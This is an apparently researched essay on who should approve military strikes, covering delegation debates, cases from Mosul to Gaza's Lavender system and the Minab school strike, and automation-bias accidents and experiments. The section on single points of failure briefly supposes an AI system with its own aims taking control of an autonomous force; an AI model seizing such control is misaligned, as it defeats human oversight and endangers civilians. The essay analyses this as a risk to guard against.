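Hill and Niemi's alternative is flexive command, which gives each decision to the person who can make the best choice in time to affect the outcome, rather than returning all decisions to headquarters. They distinguish situational awareness, which is knowing what is happening, from situational understanding, which is knowing why it is happening and what to do. Sensors and networks are making awareness widely available, but understanding remains rare. The person who has it may be a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away.

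Commanders should ask how fast the decision cycle is and whether they can control it, how complex the problem is, how burdensome communication is, and what failure would mean politically and strategically. The table lists what Hill and Niemi think should move a decision toward front-line leaders or senior commanders.

| Move the decision up when | Move the decision down when |
|---|---|
| failure would have strategic consequences | the decision has to be fast |
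| the problem is difficult and new | important details do not get through existing communications |
| learning from mistakes is expensive | the force has to adapt |
| there are few operations in total | many operations are under way at once |
| | communications are poor |

Headquarters can put many people to work on a hard problem, but it is not always better placed to solve it, because separate units can try different solutions. When the Apollo 13 astronauts needed an improvised air filter, they relied on a larger and more expert team of engineers on the ground. In Normandy in 1944, a soldier thought of fitting American tanks with steel prongs to break through the hedgerows. His local commander let him try it, it worked, and the army made it standard.

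In the launcher case, the short stay and a long queue of other requests would be reasons to let the front-line leader decide. The farmhouse would be a reason to leave the decision to a senior commander, and a border two kilometres away would be a much stronger one.

Flexive command differs less from Army doctrine than its name suggests. The Army's 2019 manual, published two years after the essay, also tells commanders to fit the level of control to the situation. Hill and Niemi concede that their idea offers few simple rules, and it doesn't specify who decides where the situation is best understood. A general with live video may sincerely believe that it is best understood at the general's own headquarters. Deciding this for each target would add another delay, so officers would need to decide it beforehand for most kinds of target.

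Jules Hurst proposes a test for software that could help with that sorting. In Modern War Institute's *The Autonomy Papers 2025* (2025), Hurst argues that algorithms that identify objects should run unsupervised only if the likely harm from a mistake is small compared with the benefit, the harm is reversible, or an operator can limit the risk. A spam filter passes because its user can recover a lost email, but a naval mine that mistakes a ferry for a warship does not. By the same reasoning, an army could delegate jamming to more junior leaders than shelling, because a platoon leader who wrongly jams a drone can usually switch the jammer off, while nobody can take back a shell.

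### What if nobody is left to refuse?

Every officer in an approval chain adds delay but can also refuse. In *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Forethought, October 2026), Torges argues that militaries could lose this protection as they replace officers and soldiers with machines.

A broad order, such as to take an island, becomes thousands of narrower ones as it passes down an army's ranks. The army can act together only because people at each level normally obey. But subordinates keep a little independence. They can question an order that does not fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is manifestly unlawful. This independence may stop a corrupt or mistaken order at the top from spreading through the whole force.

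Machines that always obey would remove this check one level at a time. A pilot may first direct a few drones in place of human wingmen, who could have hesitated. A lead drone may then divide an order among a swarm, and another system may coordinate several swarms. In the extreme case, one person at the top commands a fully autonomous force. A hacker, a leader planning a coup or an AI system with aims of its own would then need to take control of only that position. Torges stresses that the danger grows long before this extreme, as fewer people control a decisive share of the force.

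Suppose a general unlawfully orders 1,000 crews to surround a parliament, and each crew has a one-in-five chance of refusing. About 200 crews stay where they are, and the coup may fail. If one operator controls the same firepower and has the same chance of refusing, there is an 80% chance that the whole force moves. This comparison somewhat overstates the protection that separate crews provide, because soldiers often follow those around them and some coups meet little resistance in the ranks.

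Torges borrows three kinds of safeguard from the control of nuclear weapons:

- **Integrity of command.** The force acts only on genuine orders, which it checks by cryptographic means.
- **Containment.** No single person or system can reach too much of the force, and its parts do not all share one weakness.
- **Soundness of command.** More than one party must agree to commit the force, or those lower down can refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

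Commanders have good reason to adopt the first two, which protect their own control. They often resist the third because it limits what they can do, and it usually requires their consent. Only the third would replace what human subordinates now provide. Designers could prevent that loss by programming machines to refuse certain orders, but somebody with power over the force would have to accept machines that can refuse their own commander's orders.

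The argument also shows that speed does not depend on delegation. A general who commands machines directly can act very quickly without trusting any captains. Giving authority to many front-line leaders has a benefit missing from the speed argument, because it spreads control of the force. A lieutenant with fifty attack drones has no subordinates who can refuse an unlawful order, but if the lieutenant misuses the drones or the enemy captures the lieutenant's network, only those fifty drones are affected.

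### On which facts do the two sides disagree?

An unreliable link to higher headquarters changes the balance between senior review and local approval very little in the launcher example, because the wait for review already loses most of the launchers. If the link fails half the time and the unit cannot wait for it to return, senior review reaches about 6 launchers in 100 in time, down from 12, while local approval still reaches 41. Senior review is then better only if the harm from a wrong strike is more than about 8 times the benefit of a right one, compared with about 7 times when the link works.

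Jamming strengthens the case for delegation more when the target is fixed than when it is moving, even though speed is a weaker reason to delegate for fixed targets. With working links, senior review was always better for a fixed target. If the link fails half the time, senior review allows 48 right strikes and 2 wrong ones per 100 targets, against 90 and 10 under local approval. Senior review is then better only if a wrong strike does more than about 5 times as much harm as a right one does good. However, a unit facing a fixed target can often wait for the link to come back.

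The two sides also disagree about how often a tactical mistake starts a larger war. Suppose such a war would do as much harm as 100,000 correct strikes do good. If one wrong strike in 1,000 starts one, that risk increases the average harm of a wrong strike by as much as 100 correct strikes do good, which rules out local approval. If the rate is one in 100,000, the increase is equivalent to only one correct strike, and local approval may still be worthwhile. No army has enough experience of such wars to distinguish between these rates, so officers who agree about everything else can reasonably disagree about delegation near a border.

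Another disagreement is about the effect of giving a headquarters live data. Boone and Corrado think the headquarters tends to intervene and that its interventions do harm, while Hill and Niemi think it may understand the situation better than the unit. Armies could test this fairly easily by logging every occasion in an exercise when a headquarters overrules a unit and having umpires judge whether the change helped.

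## What happened when militaries delegated strike authority?

On several occasions since 2016, American and Israeli forces have let lower-ranking personnel approve strikes. Civilian deaths usually rose afterwards. But the same governments often widened the range of targets or accepted more civilian harm at about the same time, so the rise is weaker evidence against delegation than it first seems.

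### Mosul and Raqqa

Iraqi troops began to retake Mosul from Islamic State in October 2016. The American-led coalition supporting them usually approved air strikes through a strike cell, a headquarters team that reviewed targets and directed aircraft. That December Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, the coalition's commander, issued a directive that let some coalition officers near the front call in strikes without going through the cell, so that advancing Iraqi units would get support sooner. This removed at least one wait from the approval process, but no published approval times show how much time it saved.

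In March 2017 a coalition bomb brought down a building in Mosul and killed more than 100 people sheltering there (ProPublica, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, 2026). US investigators concluded that the bomb, meant for two snipers, had set off explosives that Islamic State had put in the building, and that nobody in the coalition had known about the civilians inside. Requiring another person's approval would have prevented the strike only if that person had known more than the troops did.

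Airwars (2018), a London group that monitors civilian harm, found that allegations of civilian casualties in Mosul closely tracked the number of munitions the coalition fired. If delegation had made each strike more careless, allegations should have risen faster than munitions. This evidence is rough, because allegations are not confirmed deaths, and easier approval may be one reason the coalition fired more.

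The battle for Raqqa, in Syria, followed later in 2017. *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022) reports that Amnesty International and Airwars verified 641 civilian deaths there and estimated the total at 1,600. The Pentagon asked the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to find out what had gone wrong. *Civilian Casualties*, by Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently, reports that RAND's researchers interviewed more than 80 people, from commanders and pilots to aid workers.

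RAND's 2022 report named conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence as the major causes of civilian deaths in Raqqa, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don’t do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). It also found that the Pentagon had followed its own procedures, but that the coalition and its allies had made things worse by encircling the city and by relying on air power to keep fewer troops on the ground (Washington Examiner, *US and allies didn’t do enough to lessen civilian casualties*). Junior officers did not make those strategic choices, so a captain who approved a strike in Raqqa was working within a plan that had already put civilians in greater danger.

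### Talon Anvil

The strongest evidence against delegation comes from Talon Anvil, a secret American strike cell that directed much of the air war against Islamic State in Syria. The New York Times exposed it in December 2021. The highest-ranking enlisted member on duty from Delta Force, an Army special operations unit, had the authority to order a strike (The Week's *NYT*). That person was often a sergeant, far below the officers who usually approve air strikes.

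About 20 people ran the cell in three shifts around the clock. According to The New Arab's *Secret US military unit 'killed civilians' in anti-IS operations in Syria, Iraq*, they avoided the rules on verifying targets by claiming that strikes were self-defence, which let them work faster and without oversight. A broad reading of self-defence allows units to bypass the approval chain in this way.

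Civilian deaths rose each year and alarmed U.S. intelligence officials. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, said civilian casualties were ten times higher in Syria than in similar missions in Afghanistan. The New York Times reported that the cell ordered a 2019 bombing that killed dozens of civilians, and that the military hid the bombing from the public.

*U.S. Strike Cells: Dispelling the Myths*, published by West Point's Lieber Institute, disputes this account. It contrasts American practice with Russia's deliberate attacks on hospitals and markets. The contrast is fair, but it does not answer the narrower complaint that one American cell skipped the US military's own checks.

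The main fault was probably the lack of an outside check rather than low rank. A colonel could have misused the self-defence label in the same way. Having to prove each claim to somebody outside the cell would have kept even a sergeant from misusing it for long. The officials who noticed the deaths had no power to stop the next strike.

### Afghanistan from 2017

In 2017 the White House let Defense Secretary James Mattis change the rules of engagement in Afghanistan as he saw fit and speed up the fight against the Taliban, Just Security reported at the time. Mattis dropped a rule that had limited air strikes mostly to enemies close to American troops or the Afghan units they advised. Besides the shift in authority from the White House to the Pentagon, this greatly expanded the range of permitted targets. Commanders could now attack the Taliban in their camps without waiting for them to come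 near friendly troops.

Neta Crawford, co-director of the Costs of War project at Brown University, calculated that international air strikes in Afghanistan killed about 330% more civilians in 2019 than in 2016. The US Air Force's count of weapons released there by American aircraft grew even more, from 1,337 to 7,423.

Civilian deaths rose to 4.3 times their earlier level while the number of weapons rose to 5.6 times its earlier level, so deaths per weapon fell by about 23%. By this crude measure, which ignores differences between targets and unrecorded deaths, the average strike did not become more dangerous to civilians. Most of the extra harm came from bombing far more often. This suggests that limiting the number or type of strikes would have saved more civilians than requiring more senior approval.

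### Who could approve strikes in Gaza?

The Israeli case is the best documented and involved far more deaths. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Israel was still fighting Hamas-led attackers inside its borders, the military leadership gave mid-ranking officers authority to strike thousands of targets that had not been a priority in earlier wars. The order allowed them to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation by several reporters, describes the order based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials and on military orders that the newspaper verified.

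In previous conflicts with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. Sometimes they could risk five civilian deaths, and the limit rarely reached ten. A senior officer said the leadership changed the rules because it thought Israel's existence was under threat and also feared an invasion from Lebanon.

| Strike | Who could approve it |
|---|---|
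| Up to 20 civilians at risk, from 7 October 2023 | Mid-ranking officers |
| Too close to a sensitive site such as a school or clinic | Senior commanders, who regularly agreed |
| More than 100 civilians at risk, to kill a Hamas leader | Senior generals, and sometimes political leaders |
| More than 10 civilians at risk, to kill a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat, from 5 November 2023 | Officers needed special permission |

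The military tightened the rules again by late January 2024, but mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered ten civilians or fewer.

The order made the campaign very fast. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks, or about 600 a day, and the air force used up much of its list of vetted targets within days. Intelligence officers then came under heavy pressure to find more. Five officers told the Times that the military encouraged many of them to propose a set number of targets each day.

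### The Gospel, Lavender and twenty seconds

Two decision-support systems helped Israeli officers keep up with this demand. The Gospel cross-referenced phone conversations, satellite images and phone signals, and in a day it could list dozens of buildings to attack. Lavender listed people the military suspected of being militants.

Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks, according to *Lavender*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news website +972 Magazine. The army gave officers sweeping approval to use the lists and did not require them to check the raw intelligence behind each name. One source called the human reviewer a "rubber stamp" and described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. Sources also said the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong. If that rate held for the whole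 list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked.

The Israeli military denies that it worked this way. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes its reply that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. The military told the Times that AI was never more than the starting point of human verification, and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

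Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that the two accounts differ but partly agree. At least eight officers told the Times that the amount of checking varied from unit to unit. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his part in Hamas's military wing, while three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military may therefore have had the policy it describes while some units ignored it.

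The 20-second figure is one person's account of their own habit, so it can't be treated as an average, but it does show how quickly people had to work to keep up. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours, which 20 people could finish in little more than a working day. At an hour each, they would take 100 officers about 46 eight-hour days. Tracing the phones of a building's other residents, one of the better precautions, could alone take more than an hour.

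When officers lacked that time, they used a model to estimate how many civilians were in a building. It divided Gaza into 620 sectors and estimated how many residents had left each one based on phone signals. In November 2023 a strike aimed at a tunnel hit a house where, according to two survivors, 52 people were sheltering, and killed at least 42 people. The model's estimate for the house would have been only a handful of people because the neighbourhood was mostly empty.

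Delegation shortened the wait for permission, but a longer delay remained between checking a target and striking it, so quick approval did not guarantee current information either. Eight officers said hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike. In one attack on a man who moved money for a militant group, officers had last checked his location seven hours before the strike. He was not there, and the bomb killed two women.

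Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere. More than 15,000 Palestinians died in the first two months, according to Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed, but said it had always followed the law. It pointed to the scale of the Hamas attack, the tunnel network and the fighters hiding among civilians.

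### What changed in American approvals in 2025 and 2026?

For years, the United States required very senior officials to approve strikes and raids outside conventional battlefields. A leaked military study of drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 listed seven decision-makers, including the president, any of whom could stop a strike (CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*). The Intercept, which published the study, reported that the president took 58 days on average to approve a target. Forces then had 60 days to attack, so the wait for approval came before anyone had the target in view. The Biden administration used a similar system, with reviews by the Joint Staff and the executive branch.

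In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to decide whom to strike and widened the range of targets. Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) reports that the new rules let senior officers attack members of designated terrorist groups without White House approval. Commanders had complained that Washington's involvement made them too slow to hit targets that might soon move. A senior defence official told CBS News that the change could weaken terrorist groups faster but raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

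Politicians delegated this authority to senior commanders. It did not extend to junior officers like the platoon leader in the launcher example.

Strikes in Somalia rose from 21 in 2024 to at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term, according to figures in ProPublica. Reported deaths, which include militants, rose from 189 to as many as 359. Deaths per strike fell from nine to about three, so the increase in deaths came from the greater number of strikes, as in Afghanistan. The totals don't show how many of the dead were civilians. Villagers said that a missile in September 2025 killed a respected clan mediator, but the military said it had targeted an arms dealer.

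An American air campaign in Yemen in spring 2025 killed 153 civilians, most of them in two strikes, and wounded 243 (Defense One, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, 2026). But Hegseth had also begun to dismantle the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm. Its staff mapped where civilians lived, updated lists of protected sites and sometimes argued against proposed strikes. The programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen, and US Central Command's team fell from 16 to one. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that the department had violated its own policy and federal law on civilian harm, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*.

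Hegseth had asked the top commanders about the cuts beforehand. They stood to gain authority over strikes, and all of them opposed abolishing the programme, whose staff helped them use that authority well. Central Command warned that losing staff would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. In April 2026 a senior Pentagon official proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, and the same commanders supported the plan.

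### Was it the rank or the limit?

None of these changes moved authority down while leaving everything else alone.

| Change | Approver before | Approver after | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, December 2016 | Headquarters strike cell | Some officers near the front | Fighting spread through a crowded city |
| Talon Anvil | Higher-ranking officers | Senior enlisted operator on duty | Self-defence claims replaced normal checks |
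| Afghanistan, 2017 | Commanders under White House limits | Commanders under Pentagon limits | Targets no longer had to be near friendly troops |
| Gaza, October 2023 | Officers with limits that rarely reached 10 civilians | Mid-ranking officers | A limit of 20, more kinds of target, fewer warnings, heavy use of AI |
| US counterterrorism, 2025 | Senior officials in Washington | Military commanders | More kinds of target and far fewer civilian-protection staff |

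An invented example shows how different the effects of a commander's rank and the casualty limit can be. Suppose a brigade receives 100 strike requests. Its staff expect no civilian deaths from 60 of them, two deaths from each of another 30, and ten from each of the last 10. The brigade commander may approve only the first group. The division commander may accept up to five deaths per strike and approves 20 of the middle 30, so 40 civilian deaths are expected.

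If the division lets the brigade decide the middle group, and the brigade approves all 30, the toll rises by 20 deaths to 60. If the division instead keeps its authority but raises its own limit to ten, and approves the last 10 requests as well, the toll rises by 100 to 140. Delegation would add more deaths if it also led the brigade to strike much more often, as happened in several of the real cases.

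Evidence from Gaza supports the idea that the limit on civilian risk matters more than who approves a strike. Senior generals and political leaders approved strikes expected to endanger more than 100 civilians, the highest risk accepted. One of these strikes killed the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari and, by Airwars' estimate, at least 125 other people. Requiring senior approval did not prevent these strikes, just as Donald Rumsfeld's personal review of proposed strikes in 2003 had not led him to reject them.

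Precautions can also change while the target stays the same. In 2014 the Israeli air force telephoned two neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile before striking the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a militant commander, and everyone escaped. On 10 October 2023 it struck without warning, killing al-Najjar and 20 relatives. The order of 7 October had made such warnings optional, but a mid-ranking officer could still have given one as easily as a general.

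The closest thing to a test of tightening limits on strike authority comes from Afghanistan, where in July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal restricted air strikes on houses where civilians might be present, with exceptions for troops in danger. Leaders on the ground still had to judge whether a strike was justified, but under a much stricter limit. UN figures for civilians killed in air strikes by international and Afghan forces fell from 552 in 2008 to 359 in 2009 and 171 in 2010, although the number of American troops roughly tripled over those years. Other tactics also changed, so the directive can't explain the whole decline.

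Soldiers complained that McChrystal's rules left them exposed, partly because intermediate headquarters had added their own restrictions. General David Petraeus, who took over in 2010, barred subordinate commanders from tightening the rules further without his approval. A limit set at the top can therefore still cause delay if each level of command adds its own margin of safety.

### When more senior review did not help

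In June 2015, well before the coalition loosened approvals in Iraq, Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in the town of Hawija. The coalition had planned the strike in advance and estimated that it would kill no civilians. The explosives inside the factory blew up much of the district and killed at least 70 people. PAX and Airwars' *Through the Rubble* (2020) also examines the longer-term harm to the town. Such estimates leave out secondary explosions, so another officer relying on the same estimate would have made the same mistake.

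The worst recent failure also involved a planned target. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit a primary school in the city of Minab. Iranian state media reported that the dead included 168 children and 14 teachers. The school stood a few yards from an Iranian naval base and had once been part of the base, but maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013. The preliminary US finding was that outdated targeting data led to the strike, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

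Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting software contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that the military ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). Senior commanders disregarded the warnings and approved the strikes, according to tportal's *Otkrivena pozadina jednog od najkrvavijih američkih napada u Iranu* (2026), a Croatian account of the same report. The Pentagon has not released its full investigation. An official said the failures went back years and involved several layers (Egypt Independent).

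The target at Minab was a building, which could not move, so striking quickly gained almost nothing. The earlier calculation favoured senior review for fixed targets only on the assumption that senior officers made fewer mistakes. At Minab they apparently worked from the same outdated data as everybody else and overrode the one signal that might have corrected it.

AI may have made the error more likely. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that investigators also blamed staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. But some targeting experts think software could have helped, since an automatic comparison with public maps might have flagged the school for human review (The Decoder, *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*). *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups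 Minab with two earlier American strikes, on the Kunduz hospital in 2015 and in Kabul in 2021.

The Kunduz strike is a warning against trusting the person on the spot too much, because the American ground commander who authorised it could not see the building. On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine members of his family, seven of them children. A strike cell had followed the man's car for about eight hours and believed he was preparing a bombing. This case is harder to classify because the military treated the attack as self-defence, so it is weak evidence about the ordinary process of senior approval. But it does show that hours of watching by many people can strengthen a mistaken belief.

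The Air Force's inspector general reviewed the Kabul strike and found that the team had interpreted what it saw to fit what it expected. Video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, but the team did not notice. The inspector general recommended that strike cells include people whose job is to challenge the team's assumptions. Defense One reports that civilian-protection staff did that work in some commands until Hegseth cut most of their posts.

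## How well do people judge when a machine sets the pace?

The American team that mistook an aid worker for a bomber in Kabul had watched him for hours. A warship's crew may have only a few minutes to judge an approaching aircraft, and most of what they know about it comes from a screen.

People make two opposite mistakes with such systems. One is automation bias, which can persist even when other evidence contradicts the machine, according to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides this bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. A brigade commits an error of commission if it shells a farmer's lorry because the software labelled it a launcher, and an error of omission if it overlooks a real launcher because the software gave no alert. The other mistake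 is algorithm aversion, the rejection of sound advice from a machine in favour of one's own judgement.

Better software can make automation bias worse. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct labels has little reason to examine the next one. Better software may still be worth having. If 10% of labels are wrong and the operator catches half of the errors, 5% of labels stay wrong, compared with 1.8% if 2% are wrong and the operator catches only a tenth of the errors.

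### Why does judgement take time?

Researchers who study operators call a person's grasp of what is going on situational awareness. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by ARI, the advocacy group that wants a five-second minimum for decisions, uses the standard three-level model. An operator has to perceive what is there, understand what it means, and then project what will happen next. Each level depends on the one before.

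In the launcher example, an approver first has to see the vehicle, the tube on its back and the farmhouse. Understanding means combining these with other facts, such as whether a missile came from this valley last night. Projecting means judging whether the vehicle will leave and whether the family will be outdoors when the shells land. Projecting usually requires at least two observations some time apart, because a single picture doesn't show which way anything is moving.

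ARI describes a hypothetical intelligence officer on a destroyer who receives a recommendation to attack a boat, with a confidence score of 94%. She approves it because she has time to read the score but not to ask how the recommendation could be wrong.

An approval adds judgement only if the approver is more likely to refuse a bad recommendation than a good one. Suppose that 10 of 100 recommended strikes are wrong. An approver who has no time to examine them and refuses one in ten at random would approve 81 correct strikes and 9 wrong ones. The share of wrong strikes would still be 10%, and the force would have lost time and nine correct strikes. An approver with two minutes might refuse half of the wrong strikes and only one in 20 of the correct ones. About 5.5% of the approved strikes would then be wrong.

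Nobody has measured these refusal rates in combat. The 20 seconds per target that one Israeli source described would leave time for little more than perceiving it, but Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals in seconds were probably wrong.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and sent several radio warnings, but got no answer. Seven minutes after take-off, they shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

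The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and one had reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The Navy's investigation concluded that stress and fixation on the task may have led them to unconsciously distort the data to fit an attack they expected.

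The display made it easier to misjudge whether the aircraft was climbing. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so somebody had to read it from a smaller display and compare two readings. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat, while also directing the fight with the gunboats. The captain of a nearby frigate later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

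The display, the crew's handling of stress and the shortage of time were therefore more at fault than the sensors or software. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion because, in their view, the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. This slightly overstates what Aegis did, since it supplied the right altitude and code but people still had to conclude from them that the aircraft was an airliner.

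### The Patriot batteries, 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its operators can approve each launch or let it fire automatically at certain threats unless they intervene. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew saw what appeared to be an incoming missile. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer, got no reply, and fired in self-defence. The jet's identification equipment had probably failed.

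According to ARI, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The British inquiry put the time for the decision at about one minute, and its figure deserves more weight because its members investigated the accident directly. They also found that the software would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was about to change. More time would therefore have helped, but the crew had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. The criteria for classifying an object as a missile were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and the battery lacked the links to its headquarters that could have given it a fuller picture of the airspace.

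On 2 April, a Patriot battery also shot down an American F/A-18, after Patriot equipment produced a false track of a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the order was only to ready the launchers, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. The operators' misunderstanding of the mode mattered as much as the false track.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that real targets were rare. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles during the main fighting, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If software wrongly labelled one sortie in 1,000 as a missile, it would produce 41 false alarms alongside the nine real ones. A crew that trusted every alarm because the system was right about 99.9% of friendly aircraft would be wrong on roughly four alarms in five.

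### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles, about a minute apart, at American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. One hit a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The other passed a plane-length or two behind a second jet, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, who were attacking the carrier group that night.

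The system that identifies friendly aircraft had broken down repeatedly for weeks, and so had Link 16, the data link that shares their positions. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on duty did not know the identification system was down, so the lack of a friendly signal looked to them like evidence of an enemy. They also thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. The Navy later traced part of the identification problem to software used across its Aegis ships and has spent more than $55 million fixing such faults since the accident.

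The Gettysburg had also had little practice with the carrier group, having operated with it on only seven of the 45 days before the accident. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists as causes too little joint training, poor cohesion and too little "forceful backup" from the captain's own crew. The investigators blamed the captain most. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes the judgement that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and adds that the crew had relied too much on the ship's technology.

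The strike group's own watch officers were also slow to understand what was happening. A military lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that the ship had identified as a missile, and somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the officer in charge of the watch did not give the order to cease fire for almost five minutes. That officer was effectively a human on the loop, who could stop the firing but did not understand the situation soon enough to do so in time.

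| Accident | What the crew believed | Time | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A fighter was descending to attack | About 3 minutes 40 seconds to decide | Display, stress, competing tasks |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | A missile was homing in on their radar | About a minute to decide | Classification rules, training, missing links |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile was coming | Fired once the launchers were ready | False track, automatic mode |
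| Gettysburg, 2024 | Houthi missiles were coming | Two launches about a minute apart | Identification equipment, training, the captain's decision |

### What do experiments show?

Accident reports describe only cases where judgement failed, so they can't show how often people follow bad advice from a machine. Researchers have to measure that by deliberately giving people bad advice.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether the adviser was described as thoroughly tested or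 still in testing.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this over-trust levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered the factual questions about AI correctly, so the study is mainly about beginners.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9%. About half of the advice was wrong, so the rates per piece of wrong advice were roughly 8% and 18%. The cadets also paid more attention to how well the AI had been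 tested, changing their answers 8.5% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing. The comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which is probably much too high. If half of the advice was correct, people would have rejected nearly all of the correct advice. The paper counts advice as followed only when a participant changed an answer, so the 45% seems to include trials in which the participant already had the right answer.

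The cadets' lower rate of automation bias looks real, but it isn't clear that training produced it, because people weren't assigned to West Point at random. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice rounds against 52% for the public, which is close to guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also earned only a tiny amount of course credit and were not tired, frightened or responsible for anyone's life, so the study is better evidence of how new officers judge at the start of their careers than of how they would judge in combat.

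Studies of more senior officers have mostly measured their attitudes. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) surveyed students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, many of whom had deployed to combat and made decisions about drones. They read a scenario in which AI supported tactical or strategic decisions, under human or machine oversight, and rated their trust and support from one to five. A baseline group read a scenario without these details.

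Trust was 18.8% below the baseline when a machine oversaw strategic decisions, and 10.5% below when a person did. Officers supported tactical AI overseen by a machine more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they expect it to shorten the time between finding and striking a target. In another study, Lushenko finds that trust also depends on a system's precision, whether it is lethal, how well it protects civilians and how it is regulated. These officers are closer than cadets to the people who approve strikes, but their ratings of scenarios do not show whether they would notice a wrong label. The results suggest that distrust alone may not stop officers from adopting a system.

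### Can machines plan better than officers?

The US Air Force has compared people and software in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second trial, in 2025, the software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people, according to Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and the Air Force rated their accuracy as on par with people's. A senior officer gave a more measured view soon afterwards, according to TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

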